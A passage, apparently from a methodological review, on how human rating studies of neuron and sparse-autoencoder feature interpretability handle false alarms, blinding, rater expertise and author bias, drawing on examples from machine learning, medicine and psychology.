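where p is the probability of choosing an image in a uniform sample and q is the probability actually used. An image that was 50 times as likely to be chosen as in a uniform sample counts for one fiftieth as much. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

Raters also make mistakes. Workers on Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time on images whose correct labels were known. At that error rate, a rater looking for a rare concept would select far more wrong images than right ones. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a ground beetle, a single rater would select about 39 of them, along with nearly 11,500 images of other things.

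To deal with this, the researchers collected three ratings per image and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the description really fitted. If η is the error rate, β the probability before seeing any ratings, and y of the m raters say yes, then

odds that it fits = β/(1 − β) × ((1 − η)/η)^(2y − m)

With η = 0.23 and β = 0.05, two yes answers out of three give a probability of only 15% that the image fits, although a majority vote would count it as fitting. Three yes answers give 66%. The result depends heavily on the estimated error rate. An earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), estimated this rate at 13% from a smaller test with five neurons, which would raise the probability after three yes answers to 94%. The calculation also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but all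 three could misjudge an ambiguous image.

The main study tested five methods of describing neurons on 100 neurons from each of two image networks, and cost $2,160. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2. It is designed to describe the whole range of activations, while two methods based on large language models focused on the top examples and did worse.

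This ranking needs some caution because the researchers used SigLIP to set β separately for each image, and Linear Explanations had also used SigLIP to write its descriptions. When the researchers used the same β for every image, the average correlation for Linear Explanations fell from 0.18 to 0.13 in one network and from 0.25 to 0.10 in the other. It still ranked first among the five methods in both networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect, the next-best method, was no longer statistically significant in either.

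### The line-up

Statisticians have a similar problem with graphs. A scatterplot of two unrelated variables may seem to show a trend, and an analyst hoping for one is likely to see it. In 2009, Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed a test modelled on a police line-up, and in 2010 Hadley Wickham and colleagues presented the test to data visualisation researchers.

The analyst makes m − 1 null displays, which show what the data might look like if there were nothing to find. For a scatterplot, the analyst can make these by shuffling the values of one variable. The analyst then hides the real display among them and asks someone who hasn't seen the data which display stands out. If the real data contain no pattern, each display is equally likely to be the most striking, so the viewer picks the real one with probability 1/m, or 5% with 20 displays.

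More viewers make the test stronger. If five people choose independently among 20 displays, the probability that at least two of them pick the real one by luck is

1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.023

| Viewers out of five who pick the real display | Probability of at least this many by luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.12% |
| 5 | about 1 in 3.2 million |

These figures overstate the evidence if the viewers have similar tastes. In the extreme case, all five agree on which of the 20 displays is the most striking, and the chance that it happens to be the real one is still 1 in 20, so the four extra viewers add no evidence. Giving each viewer a fresh set of 19 null displays helps. Five viewers with identical tastes will then all pick the real display only if it is more striking than all 95 null displays, which has a probability of 1 in 96.

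A researcher could apply the line-up to a unit by showing a viewer 20 panels of ten sentences each. One panel would contain the unit's top-activating sentences, and the other 19 would contain random sentences. The viewer would pick the panel whose sentences seem most likely to have been selected for a reason.

A line-up is a harder test than a yes-or-no verdict. In the BERT experiment, both raters found a pattern in 14% of random sets, so two or three of the 19 random panels would probably have a theme that two people could agree on. A yes-or-no rater could accept those panels as well as the unit's, but a viewer in a line-up has to choose the panel with the strongest theme. If the unit's top sentences have only a weak theme, the viewer will often choose a random panel that happens to have a stronger one.

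The task is slow for text because each viewer has to read 200 sentences to judge one unit. Photographs are much quicker to compare. For text, a researcher could use five panels and three viewers. If the viewers guessed independently, all three would pick the right panel only 0.8% of the time.

### Random directions can pass these tests

Intruder tasks, forced choices and line-ups with random panels test whether a unit's examples have something in common that other examples lack. A random-examples control tests the same thing. These tasks can replace it because the score expected from guessing is known, but they cannot replace controls with random directions, random weights or random dictionaries.

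The top sentences for most random directions in BERT had a clear theme. If four questions about song lyrics appear next to one about tax law, a rater will find the intruder whether a neuron or a random direction selected the other four. The intruder would also be easy to find if the network had random weights. If a feature in such a network is active only on the word "papers", four of the texts will have "papers" highlighted and the fifth won't, so the rater will be right nearly every time even though training did not produce the feature.

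Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their participants did better than chance on single units, but the networks could still represent properties through combinations of units.

Researchers can still give raters the same tasks with random directions in place of learned ones. Paulo and Belrose report no such comparison for their 64%. It would be especially useful for weaker activations, where random directions seem to have much less of a theme. In a line-up, the 19 other panels could show the top sentences for random directions instead of random sentences. If a viewer picked out the unit's panel, that would be evidence that the unit differs from other directions in the same network. Judging by how often raters saw patterns in BERT's neurons and in random directions, a viewer would probably pick out a BERT neuron's panel little more often than one time in 20.

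## Blinding

When raters simply say whether a unit has a meaning, what they know about the unit can affect their verdict. For example, someone who has spent months developing a new type of SAE may look harder for a theme in a feature they know comes from it. In an intruder task or a line-up, the right answer doesn't depend on what the rater hopes to find.

Blinding keeps such knowledge from raters. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) describes experimenters as blind if they do not know which treatment each subject received and, ideally, do not know the study's purpose or expected outcome. In a rating study, researchers can hide four things from raters.

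### What raters may know

Hiding which model or method an item comes from prevents favouritism, because raters who can't tell the methods apart have to apply the same standard to each. Without blinding, a rater who wants a new method to do well may accept a weak theme from it and reject an equally weak one from the old method. The two methods then have different false-alarm rates, which distorts the comparison.

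Bolukbasi and colleagues did not tell raters which items were controls. Blinding keeps the false-alarm rate realistic, because a rater who knows that ten sentences are random has no reason to search them for a pattern.

Hiding the share of controls stops raters from adjusting their answers to match it. Raters who know that 10 of 60 items are controls may accept everything left after they have rejected ten. They will still guess the share when it is hidden, so a false-alarm rate measured in a session with many controls may underestimate the rate in a session with few.

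A researcher who wants to show that neurons have meanings may give every neuron the benefit of the doubt. Hiding the source of each neuron does not prevent this, because the leniency applies to all sources. Hiding the result the researchers hope for does, but this requires raters who don't know the study's purpose, which rules out its authors.

Readers cannot tell from the word "blinded" alone which of these things the raters knew. Under the guidelines for animal studies explained in *Reporting animal research*, researchers should describe who knew the group allocation at each stage of the experiment. Such details are often missing, even where blinding is routine. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials, 18 of which relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported that the assessors were blind, but five did not report how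 blinding was maintained.

### The softmax linear unit study

Elhage and colleagues used blind ratings to test a change in the design of language models. They wanted single neurons to have clearer meanings, so they replaced the usual nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers with the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

The function multiplies each neuron's value by a fraction that is close to zero unless the value is among the largest in the layer. For example, it turns the values (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A property with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength. This should make the network more likely to represent properties with their own neurons.

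On its own, the change made models perform like ones 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers restored performance by rescaling the layer's activations with a normalisation step after SoLU.

Three of the authors rated 60 random neurons from each of the standard and SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. The largest models had about 50 billion parameters. The raters also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU, for a total of 660. The neurons appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which model each one came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and applied the 80% standard.

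In models with up to 40 layers, the raters found about 35% of the standard neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. With 240 neurons in each group, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 16 to 34 points, so chance in the selection of neurons is unlikely to explain it. The model with only the extra normalisation fell about halfway between the two, which suggests that SoLU does not account for the whole difference.

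At 64 layers, the rates were 33% and 42%. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas, which are harder to recognise in two minutes, or that something about very deep models weakens the effect of SoLU. But each group had only 60 neurons, and the 95% interval for the difference is about −9 to 26 percentage points. The ratings therefore don't establish that SoLU helped at this size, and are only weak evidence that it helped less than in the smaller models.

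One rater accepted about 20% of the standard neurons and the other two accepted about 40%, but all three accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons. After unblinding the data, they discussed the difference and concluded that the stricter rater had been less willing to ignore small activations.

A difference in how raters judge small activations fits the results. A rater who was stricter about everything should have accepted fewer neurons from both kinds of model. SoLU suppresses small activations, so a rater who objects to them would mainly reject neurons from the standard models. The size of SoLU's advantage, 20 points or 40, therefore depends on a judgement that blinding does not standardise.

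Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the measure itself. They had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed so that their neurons have clear meanings at high activations. They now think the measure is probably a poor guide for designing models whose neurons each have a single meaning.

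The original study showed signs of the problem. SoLU shrinks properties that are spread over many neurons, but the normalisation step can enlarge them again, so the network can still use them. One author took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right" and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, far more examples failed to fit after the normalisation step than before it. Elhage and colleagues warned that this check was informal and not blind, but they found the effect striking enough to believe. The main ratings were blind, but they covered only strong activations, so even impartial raters would have missed the effect.

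### An unknown false-alarm rate

The SoLU study also shows what blinding between two models leaves open. The standard models were a comparison group, not a control with nothing to find, since many of their neurons may well have a meaning. So nobody knows how often these raters would have said yes to a meaningless neuron. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the following estimates for the smaller models if the hit rate was 0.9:

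| Assumed false-alarm rate | Standard neurons with a meaning | SoLU neurons with a meaning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 65% | 29 points |
| 14% | 28% | 61% | 33 points |
| 30% | 8% | 50% | 42 points |

SoLU has the higher estimate in every row because blind raters should have made false alarms equally often for both models. But the estimate for standard neurons ranges from 8% to 35%.

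As in the AlexNet study, each rater's false-alarm rate can be no higher than the lowest rate they gave any group, which is about 20% for the strict rater and 40% for the other two. Mixing random snippets of text in with the real examples would have allowed a direct estimate.

Blinding also cannot equalise false-alarm rates that differ because of the material, for example because one model's top examples are longer.

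### Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

Researchers have also used blind ratings to compare types of SAE. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* introduced the Gated SAE, which computes whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active. Five raters judged 150 features from SAEs for the language model Pythia 2.8B, and seven raters judged 192 features from SAEs for Gemma 7B. Half of the features came from Gated SAEs and half from ordinary ones.

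The raters saw the features in random order and did not know which SAE, layer or site in the layer each came from. The exception was the features from Gemma's attention sites, which raters judged in a separate batch because of a debugging problem, so they knew the site. They still didn't know which type of SAE had produced each feature, so this should not have favoured either type, but it could have affected comparisons between attention and the other sites.

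The researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. They compared each rater's score for a Gated feature with that rater's score for an ordinary feature from the same layer and site. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.06). The difference was 0.40 for the outputs of feed-forward layers (p = 0.003), and there was no clear difference at the other two sites. The researchers concluded only that Gated features were at least comparable to ordinary ones.

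The raters probably differed in how readily they said yes (p = 0.01). The results for both models together gave no sign that the raters differed in how much they preferred one type of SAE (p = 0.71), although the Pythia ratings alone gave a hint of it (p = 0.05). This is roughly what one would expect if each rater has a personal standard and, not knowing which type a feature comes from, applies it to both. Comparing each rater's verdicts on one type with the same rater's verdicts on the other cancels most of the difference between strict and lenient raters, but it doesn't show which raters are right about the share of features that have a meaning.

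*Jumping Ahead* used a similar design to compare JumpReLU SAEs with Gated and TopK SAEs. In a JumpReLU SAE, a feature counts as active only above a learned threshold, while a TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. Five raters each viewed one feature from each of 81 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, blind and in random order, and said whether it mostly had a single meaning. This gave 405 ratings.

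The three types had similar ratings, but with 135 ratings per type, a difference of up to about 12 points between any two could be due to chance.

The same study included a control for its automated scores but not for its human ones. A language model explained features and then predicted their activations, and the researchers repeated this for an SAE with random weights. The predictions for the random SAE were much worse than for the trained ones, but their correlation with the real activations was clearly above zero. We don't know how the human raters would have scored the random SAE's features. Mixing nine of them, unlabeled, into each rater's 81 would have increased the work by a ninth and produced 45 ratings of random directions.

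### Images generated for SAE features

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran a blinded pilot study on generated images. (This is a different Zhou from the one who worked on Network Dissection.) They took 100 random features from a variant of an SAE for the image network DINOv3 and used three methods to produce four images for each feature:

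- MACO adjusts the pixels of an image until the feature is strongly active.
- DiffExplainer adjusts the prompt of an image generator.
- EnergyDPS, the researchers' own method, uses the feature's activation to steer an image generator directly.

Four people and two AI models saw the four images in a grid, without the name of the method or the number of the feature. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. According to Zhou and colleagues, the average human scores were 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS.

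| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first but disagreed about the other two methods. Person 3 gave MACO almost the lowest possible score, while Person 1 rated it nearly as high as EnergyDPS. The simple averages of the four people's scores are 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88, so the order of the two weaker methods depends on how one combines the raters' scores.

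All three conditions used the same features and differed only in the images, so the difference of about one point on a four-point scale came from how the researchers displayed the features. Part of it may reflect image quality, because the scoring rules also reward visually informative images.

The study describes no control grids, so it is unclear how good a score of 2.92 is. A control grid could contain four images from the same generator with no feature steering it, or four images each made for a different feature. Either would show how often raters see a shared concept in clear, natural-looking pictures that were not made for the same feature.

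### Guessing the source

Raters may be able to tell which method or model produced an item even when its label has been removed. MACO's images often contain fine, unnatural textures, so anyone familiar with feature visualisation could probably recognise them. SoLU suppresses small activations, which may have left fewer faintly shaded words on the screen. Ordinary SAEs tend to have more weak activations than Gated SAEs, which could give raters a similar cue.

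Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking raters to guess the source of each item. With two equally common sources and 120 items, someone guessing at random will get 70 or more right only about 4% of the time. However, a high score is hard to interpret, because a rater who believes that SoLU works will guess "SoLU" whenever a neuron has a clear meaning, and will often be right if SoLU does work. Having people guess from the layout and shading alone, with the words replaced by blanks, would be more informative.

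### The size of the bias in medicine and biology

Medical researchers have measured how much blinding matters by having blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 such trials, which included 4,391 patients in total. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's chest pain was.

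For each trial, they calculated the odds ratio, which is the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. They then divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blind assessors' and got an average of 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were therefore 36% lower on average, which made the treatments look more effective.

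In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients. Reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias.

A bias of this size could double the gap between two methods in a rating study. Suppose blind raters accept 50 of 100 features from an old method and 60 of 100 from a new one. The odds of acceptance are 1 and 1.5, so the odds ratio is 1.5. The same exaggeration would raise it to 1.5 / 0.64, or about 2.3, the ratio if raters accepted 70 features from the new method. The gap would grow from 10 features to 20, with raters changing their minds about only 10 of the 200 features.

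The unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than the blind assessors in the treated groups and 18% fewer in the control groups. If raters of features behave the same way, a lack of blinding will raise the interpretability rates of both methods and the difference between them.

The bias varied a lot around this average. Unblinded assessors rated the treatment more favourably than blinded ones in 15 of the 21 trials. Hróbjartsson and colleagues expected more bias for more subjective outcomes and for assessors who were more involved in the trial. They found no significant link with either, but with so few trials they could easily have missed one.

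Ratings on a scale may be no less prone to observer bias than yes-or-no verdicts. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* combined 16 trials and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect of treatment by 68%, although the 95% interval runs from 14% to 230%. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports an exaggeration equivalent to 27% when the outcome is the time until an event. These percentages describe different quantities, so they don't show that scales are more prone to bias.

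The evidence is weaker when researchers compare blinded trials with unblinded ones. The same review found almost no difference in an analysis that combined objective and subjective outcomes (a ratio of 1.01). *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found no effect of blinding assessors on reported harms, even subjective ones. Perhaps assessors have weaker hopes about side effects than about whether a treatment works. Trials also differ in many other ways, which can hide a bias or make one appear where there is none. *The impact of blinding on trial results* therefore reports moderate certainty in the bias found within trials, but low certainty in comparisons between them.

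Holman and colleagues had to compare separate studies because blind studies were rare in evolutionary biology. They matched each blind experiment with a similar unblinded one and obtained effect sizes for 83 pairs. The unblinded study had the larger effect in 63% of pairs, and effects in the unblinded studies were about 27% larger on average. In a computer search of thousands of life sciences papers, they also found that unblinded papers had a higher share of statistically significant results, but exact p-values did not differ detectably. Blind and unblinded papers may differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't prove that blinding caused the differences.

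An older experiment tested more directly whether expectations affect the results people record. Some students believed that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, while others believed that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. All the rats were ordinary, and the experimenters had assigned them at random, but the students with the supposedly gifted rats recorded better performance. Some students may have handled their rats differently, which can't happen with a neuron, so this result also doesn't tell us how much bias to expect in ratings.

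*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on animal behaviour, lists four characteristics that make bias likely: a variable without a clear definition, a subject that is hard to perceive, a subjective assessment, and an observer with an interest in the result. The text on a rater's screen is easy to read, but the other three often apply to ratings of features.

Researchers could measure the bias by repeating the rat experiment with features. They would randomly label each feature from a single SAE "new method" or "old method" and compare how often raters say yes under each label. Any difference beyond chance would have to come from the labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60%, they would need about 385 ratings under each label, which would take around 19 hours in total at a minute and a half per rating.

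## Rater expertise

Blinding controls what raters know about a unit's origin, but not the knowledge and habits they bring to the task. Two researchers with SAE experience judged 40 features for *From Input to Output* (2026). For *C²R* (2026), three annotators with high-school-level English predicted when features would be active. If a study uses only one kind of rater, readers can't tell how much the results would differ with another.

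### What an expert might know

An "expert" rater may understand neural networks, have practice at rating units, or know the subject that a unit responds to. A rater can have one of these kinds of expertise without the others. For example, a researcher who has rated a thousand features but can't read Korean is a novice at rating a feature for Korean verb endings.

Expertise can change how well raters tell meaningful units from meaningless ones, or how readily they call any unit meaningful. In signal detection terms, better discrimination (a larger d′) allows more hits with fewer false alarms, while a lower threshold for calling a unit meaningful increases both hits and false alarms.

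Knowledge of neural networks could make a rater more or less accurate. Someone who knows that many units respond to a single token will check for one, while a newcomer may look only for topics and miss it. But a researcher who has read that most SAE features are interpretable may accept weak patterns, and one who has seen promising features fail closer inspection may reject good ones. Experts also disagree with each other. In the SoLU study, one rater was stricter than two co-authors.

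Practice should improve accuracy if raters find out when they are wrong. This feedback is easy to provide in a forced-choice task, but in an ordinary rating session nobody knows the right answer. After rating 500 units, a rater may be faster and more consistent but no more accurate, because no feedback has corrected a habit of accepting weak themes.

Subject knowledge probably matters most for specialised text. Suppose a unit activates on contract clauses in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. A lawyer will recognise these as indemnity clauses, while other raters may write "legal text" or give up.

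The lawyer also has more categories to try on ten random contracts. In the earlier example, a rater who would notice any of 50 properties, each present in 5% of texts, found a pattern in 44% of random sets. For a rater who would notice 100 such properties, the figure is

1 − (1 − 0.0115)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.69

or 69%. This rater has the same threshold and makes no mistakes about any text, but has a much higher false-alarm rate. Greater subject knowledge could therefore increase both hits and false alarms. However, a lawyer may also know that a certain clause appears in most contracts, and so be less impressed by finding it in several of them.

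*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested five medical experts on a task with known answers. The experts read descriptions of SAE features from a medical search model and judged whether particular passages would activate those features. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, with three misses and no false positives.

The experts could apply the descriptions, but without a lay group for comparison we don't know whether they needed their medical knowledge. The features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the test was probably easier than one with typical features. Only 15 passages could have produced a false positive, so the 95% Wilson interval for the false positive rate runs from 0% to 20%. A false positive here means applying a description to the wrong passage, which is different from seeing a meaning in a unit that has none.

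### Experts and lay people in a forced-choice task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) directly compared experts and lay people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Their units were feature maps in Inception V1, the image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Each map applies the same filter at every position in an image, and the researchers averaged its activation over all positions to get one number per image.

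The later comparison of nine image networks adapted its forced-choice task from this study. Here too, the researchers took the two photographs in each choice from opposite ends of the unit's activation range to measure the best performance people could achieve.

The first experiment had ten participants, all of whom were familiar with convolutional neural networks, the type that Inception V1 belongs to. They judged 45 feature maps with three kinds of help:

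| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% |
| Synthetic images | 82% |
| None | Close to 50% |

Without reference images, participants had no information about the particular unit. Their near-chance accuracy shows that they could not simply guess which photographs tend to activate units. Correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster on average with reference photographs than with synthetic reference images.

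The second experiment compared 10 experts with 13 lay people on 80 feature maps. Each person completed 160 main trials, which varied in the type and number of reference images and in whether these images included weakly activating ones. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy averaged over all 23 people was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images.

Borowski and colleagues expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference between the groups (F(1,21) = 0.6, p = .44). Both groups did better with photographs, and this advantage did not differ significantly between them (p = .53).

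A nonsignificant result from 23 people doesn't show that the groups were equally good. With two groups, F is the square of the t statistic, so t is about 0.77. The difference between the groups, in standard deviations, is then

d = 0.77 × √(1/10 + 1/13) ≈ 0.33

The 95% interval runs from about half a standard deviation in one direction to 1.2 in the other. If people's overall accuracy had a standard deviation of five percentage points, one group could be up to six points more accurate than the other. A gap of 20 points is therefore very unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out a gap of five points.

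The researchers also divided the experts by how much they knew about feature visualisation, the technique that produced the synthetic images. With these images, more experienced experts were less accurate in the first experiment and more accurate in the second. Some subgroups contained only one person, so this pattern is probably noise.

The design also made the groups more alike than experts and lay people might be in an ordinary rating study. The first author explained the task to each participant, and told lay people that they were looking for the "favorite images" of a "computer program". Everyone learned the right answer after each trial, and participants, especially lay people, said that this helped them find new strategies. The images were photographs, which people can compare without specialist training. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether knowledge of neural networks helps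 when everyone gets practice with feedback. A gap between the groups might well appear if the material were computer code and only one group could program.

A forced choice removes the effect of a rater's threshold, so the two groups could have had the same accuracy here even if the experts would have accepted twice as many units in a yes-or-no task.

### Crowd workers and the researchers themselves

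In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a harder task with the same network. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. They placed one patch where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose which copy activated the unit more.

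The experiment had more than 12,000 trials, with 323 crowd workers and the paper's two first authors as participants. The main analysis used 250 workers who had passed checks on attention and understanding. The researchers assigned each worker to one of five conditions, which differed in the reference images:

- synthetic images;
- photographs;
- a mixture of the two;
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch;
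- no reference images.

The workers were right 60% of the time without reference images and 66% to 68% of the time with them. The two authors were only 1 to 6 percentage points better.

The authors had designed the task, knew the network well, and each answered 900 main trials, compared with 18 for a worker. They also saw the same images again in each condition. Despite these advantages, they did only slightly better than the workers, which suggests that most of the difficulty came from the images rather than from a lack of skill. Expertise can't help much if the reference images contain little useful information. A simple rule that ignored the reference images and chose the copy whose patch covered the less varied part of the photograph was right 63% of the time.

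With two experts, both authors, we can't separate the effects of knowledge, practice and familiarity with the images, or estimate how much other experts would vary. The workers in the conditions with reference images also had some practice, since they had up to five attempts to get all four trials in a practice block right before they could start.

### Machine learning researchers as crowd workers

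The raters for *Sparse Feature Circuits* came from the Slack channel of ARENA, a training programme for AI safety research. The paper calls them crowdworkers, but it describes the channel's members as machine learning researchers interested in AI alignment and safety, so their ratings are not evidence about lay people.

The raters scored neurons and SAE features from Pythia 70M, a small language model, for interpretability from 0 to 100. Some were chosen at random, and others were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on the model's output in one of two tasks. In the grammar task, the model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". In the other, a classifier had to identify people's professions from short biographies.

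| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect in the grammar task | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect in the biography task | 36.0 | 81.5 |

SAE features scored higher than neurons in every row. Choosing units by their effect raised the average for SAE features by 10 to 29 points but made little difference for neurons.

The 32.6 for random neurons is not a false-alarm rate, because the raters were looking at real neurons with their real top-activating examples. Some of these neurons may have had a clear meaning, in which case a high score was correct. Measuring a false-alarm rate requires items with nothing to find, such as random texts with random highlighting.

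The number is also an average score rather than a share of yes answers. If a score of 50 or more counts as a yes, an average of 32.6 is compatible with any interpretability rate from 0% (if every neuron scored 32.6) to 65% (if that share of the neurons scored exactly 50 and the rest scored zero).

The raters knew about neural networks but still made a systematic mistake. They often described features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. Linguists might have noticed more of these patterns. The raters' mistake could be one reason features for the grammar task scored lower than those for the biography task, although features for professions may simply be clearer. The researchers thought different instructions might help, and acknowledged that their choice of raters had influenced the results. They expected a random sample of people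 to vary more.

### Illusory correlations among clinicians

Clinical psychology offers a better-studied example of experts who see patterns that aren't there. An illusory correlation is a reported link between two things that are unrelated, less closely related than people think, or related in the opposite way. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes the classic experiments by Loren and Jean Chapman.

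In 1967, the Chapmans asked clinicians which features in patients' drawings of people went with which symptoms. Of these clinicians, 91% reported that unusual eyes indicated suspiciousness, and 82% that a large or emphasised head indicated intelligence. Many earlier studies had found no such links.

The Chapmans then gave students drawings paired with statements about the people who had supposedly made them. The statements described symptoms that the clinicians had mentioned, but the Chapmans had assigned them at random. The students still reported the same links as the clinicians, including the one between eyes and suspiciousness.

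A second study, in 1969, had a similar result with the Rorschach test, in which patients describe what they see in inkblots. Clinicians believed that certain responses were signs of homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classified as a disorder. Students reported the same signs after seeing material that the Chapmans had designed so that the responses were unrelated to homosexuality.

Only the students saw the random pairings, while the clinicians reported what they believed they had learned from their patients. The experiments therefore did not measure the clinicians' false-alarm rate, but they do show that years of practice had not removed beliefs that novices could form from randomly labelled drawings. In a later summary, *Test results are what you think they are*, Chapman and Chapman (1982) suggest that clinicians may project their preconceptions into their descriptions of patients.

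In 1976, Dowling and Graham gave the same uncorrelated material to people with different amounts of training. They paired the names of scales from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a standard questionnaire, with statements about behaviour. One scale was "Depression", for example, and one statement was "sleeps whenever possible". No statement appeared more often with one scale than with another, but the names suggested obvious matches. According to Watts and colleagues, undergraduates reported a false link for six of the ten statements, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported one for nine.

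The graduate students did worse, but with only ten statements, a difference of three could easily be due to chance, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The course may also have hurt the students' performance by teaching them more associations. The study is better evidence that training failed to protect people from a suggestive label than that it made them more vulnerable.

### Suggestive labels and agreement between experts

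Unlike clinicians looking for signs of suspiciousness, raters of neural network units usually have no fixed belief about what a particular unit should mean, but they can acquire one if they see a proposed description first. A safety researcher who reads the label "deception" before the examples may find deception in sentences that another person would call dialogue. The five raters for *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) had at least a master's degree in computer science or linguistics. They avoided this problem in part of their task by judging whether the top-activating examples formed a coherent pattern before they saw a language model's description of it.

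Watts and colleagues trace illusory correlations partly to the attention people pay to cases in which both things are present. To judge whether a unit responds to legal text, for example, one needs four numbers:

| | Legal text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 12 | 8 |
| Unit inactive | 600 | 400 |

Here, 60% of the texts are legal whether or not the unit is active, so legal content and activation are uncorrelated. A rater who sees only top-activating examples sees only the first row. A lawyer may notice the 12 legal texts especially quickly, but needs the second row as much as any other rater to see that there is no correlation.

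High agreement between experts shows that they apply a similar standard, but they may also share a mistake, as nine out of ten clinicians did about the eyes. The two researchers who rated features for *From Input to Output* agreed on whether an interpretation was plausible for 37 of 40 features. Agreement among the five annotators for *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* was only fair to moderate, though they were judging different material from the two researchers.

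Combining several ratings also cannot correct a mistake that every rater makes, such as seeing a theme in a random set because that theme is common in the dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues found that their Bayesian method cut the number of crowd ratings needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about five, but it has the same limitation.

Warning raters about apophenia may not be enough. Watts and colleagues report that explaining a bias such as hindsight and telling people to avoid it has been largely ineffective. They knew of no similar research on illusory correlations, though one study found that people were less prone to them if they understood when such errors tend to occur. Practice sessions in which raters judge some random sets and later learn which ones were random would at least give them the feedback that ordinary sessions lack.

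### Expertise and false alarms

Experts were not much better than lay people at comparing photographs in a task with right answers. Whether experts have more or fewer false alarms when judging units is still unknown. The forced-choice studies could not measure false alarms, the ratings of neurons had no control condition in which there was nothing to find, and the clinical studies used very different material.

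A direct test would take fairly little work. If one group had a false-alarm rate of 14% and the other 30%, about 100 yes-or-no verdicts from each group on random sets would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a minute and a half per verdict, that is five hours in total. Researchers would need to recruit many people for each group, because individuals differ so much, and mix in real units to keep the raters' expectations realistic.

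To test whether knowing a subject increases false alarms, researchers could show programmers and lawyers the same random sets of code and contracts. If it does, each group will have relatively more false alarms on the material it knows. If programmers are simply more lenient than lawyers, they will say yes more often to both kinds of material.

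## Author involvement

Authors who rate units for their own paper may know as much about neural networks as any outside experts, but unlike those experts, they benefit from finding the units interpretable. If they have spent a year developing a new kind of SAE, a high interpretability rate makes that work look successful.

Authors can influence the rate in four ways, even if someone else does the rating:

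- rating the units, because a hopeful rater may accept weak patterns;
- picking the units that raters see, because promising units will do better than random ones;
- setting the threshold for a yes, for example by deciding whether a "maybe" counts;
- deciding which units count in the total, because leaving out units that would fail raises the rate.

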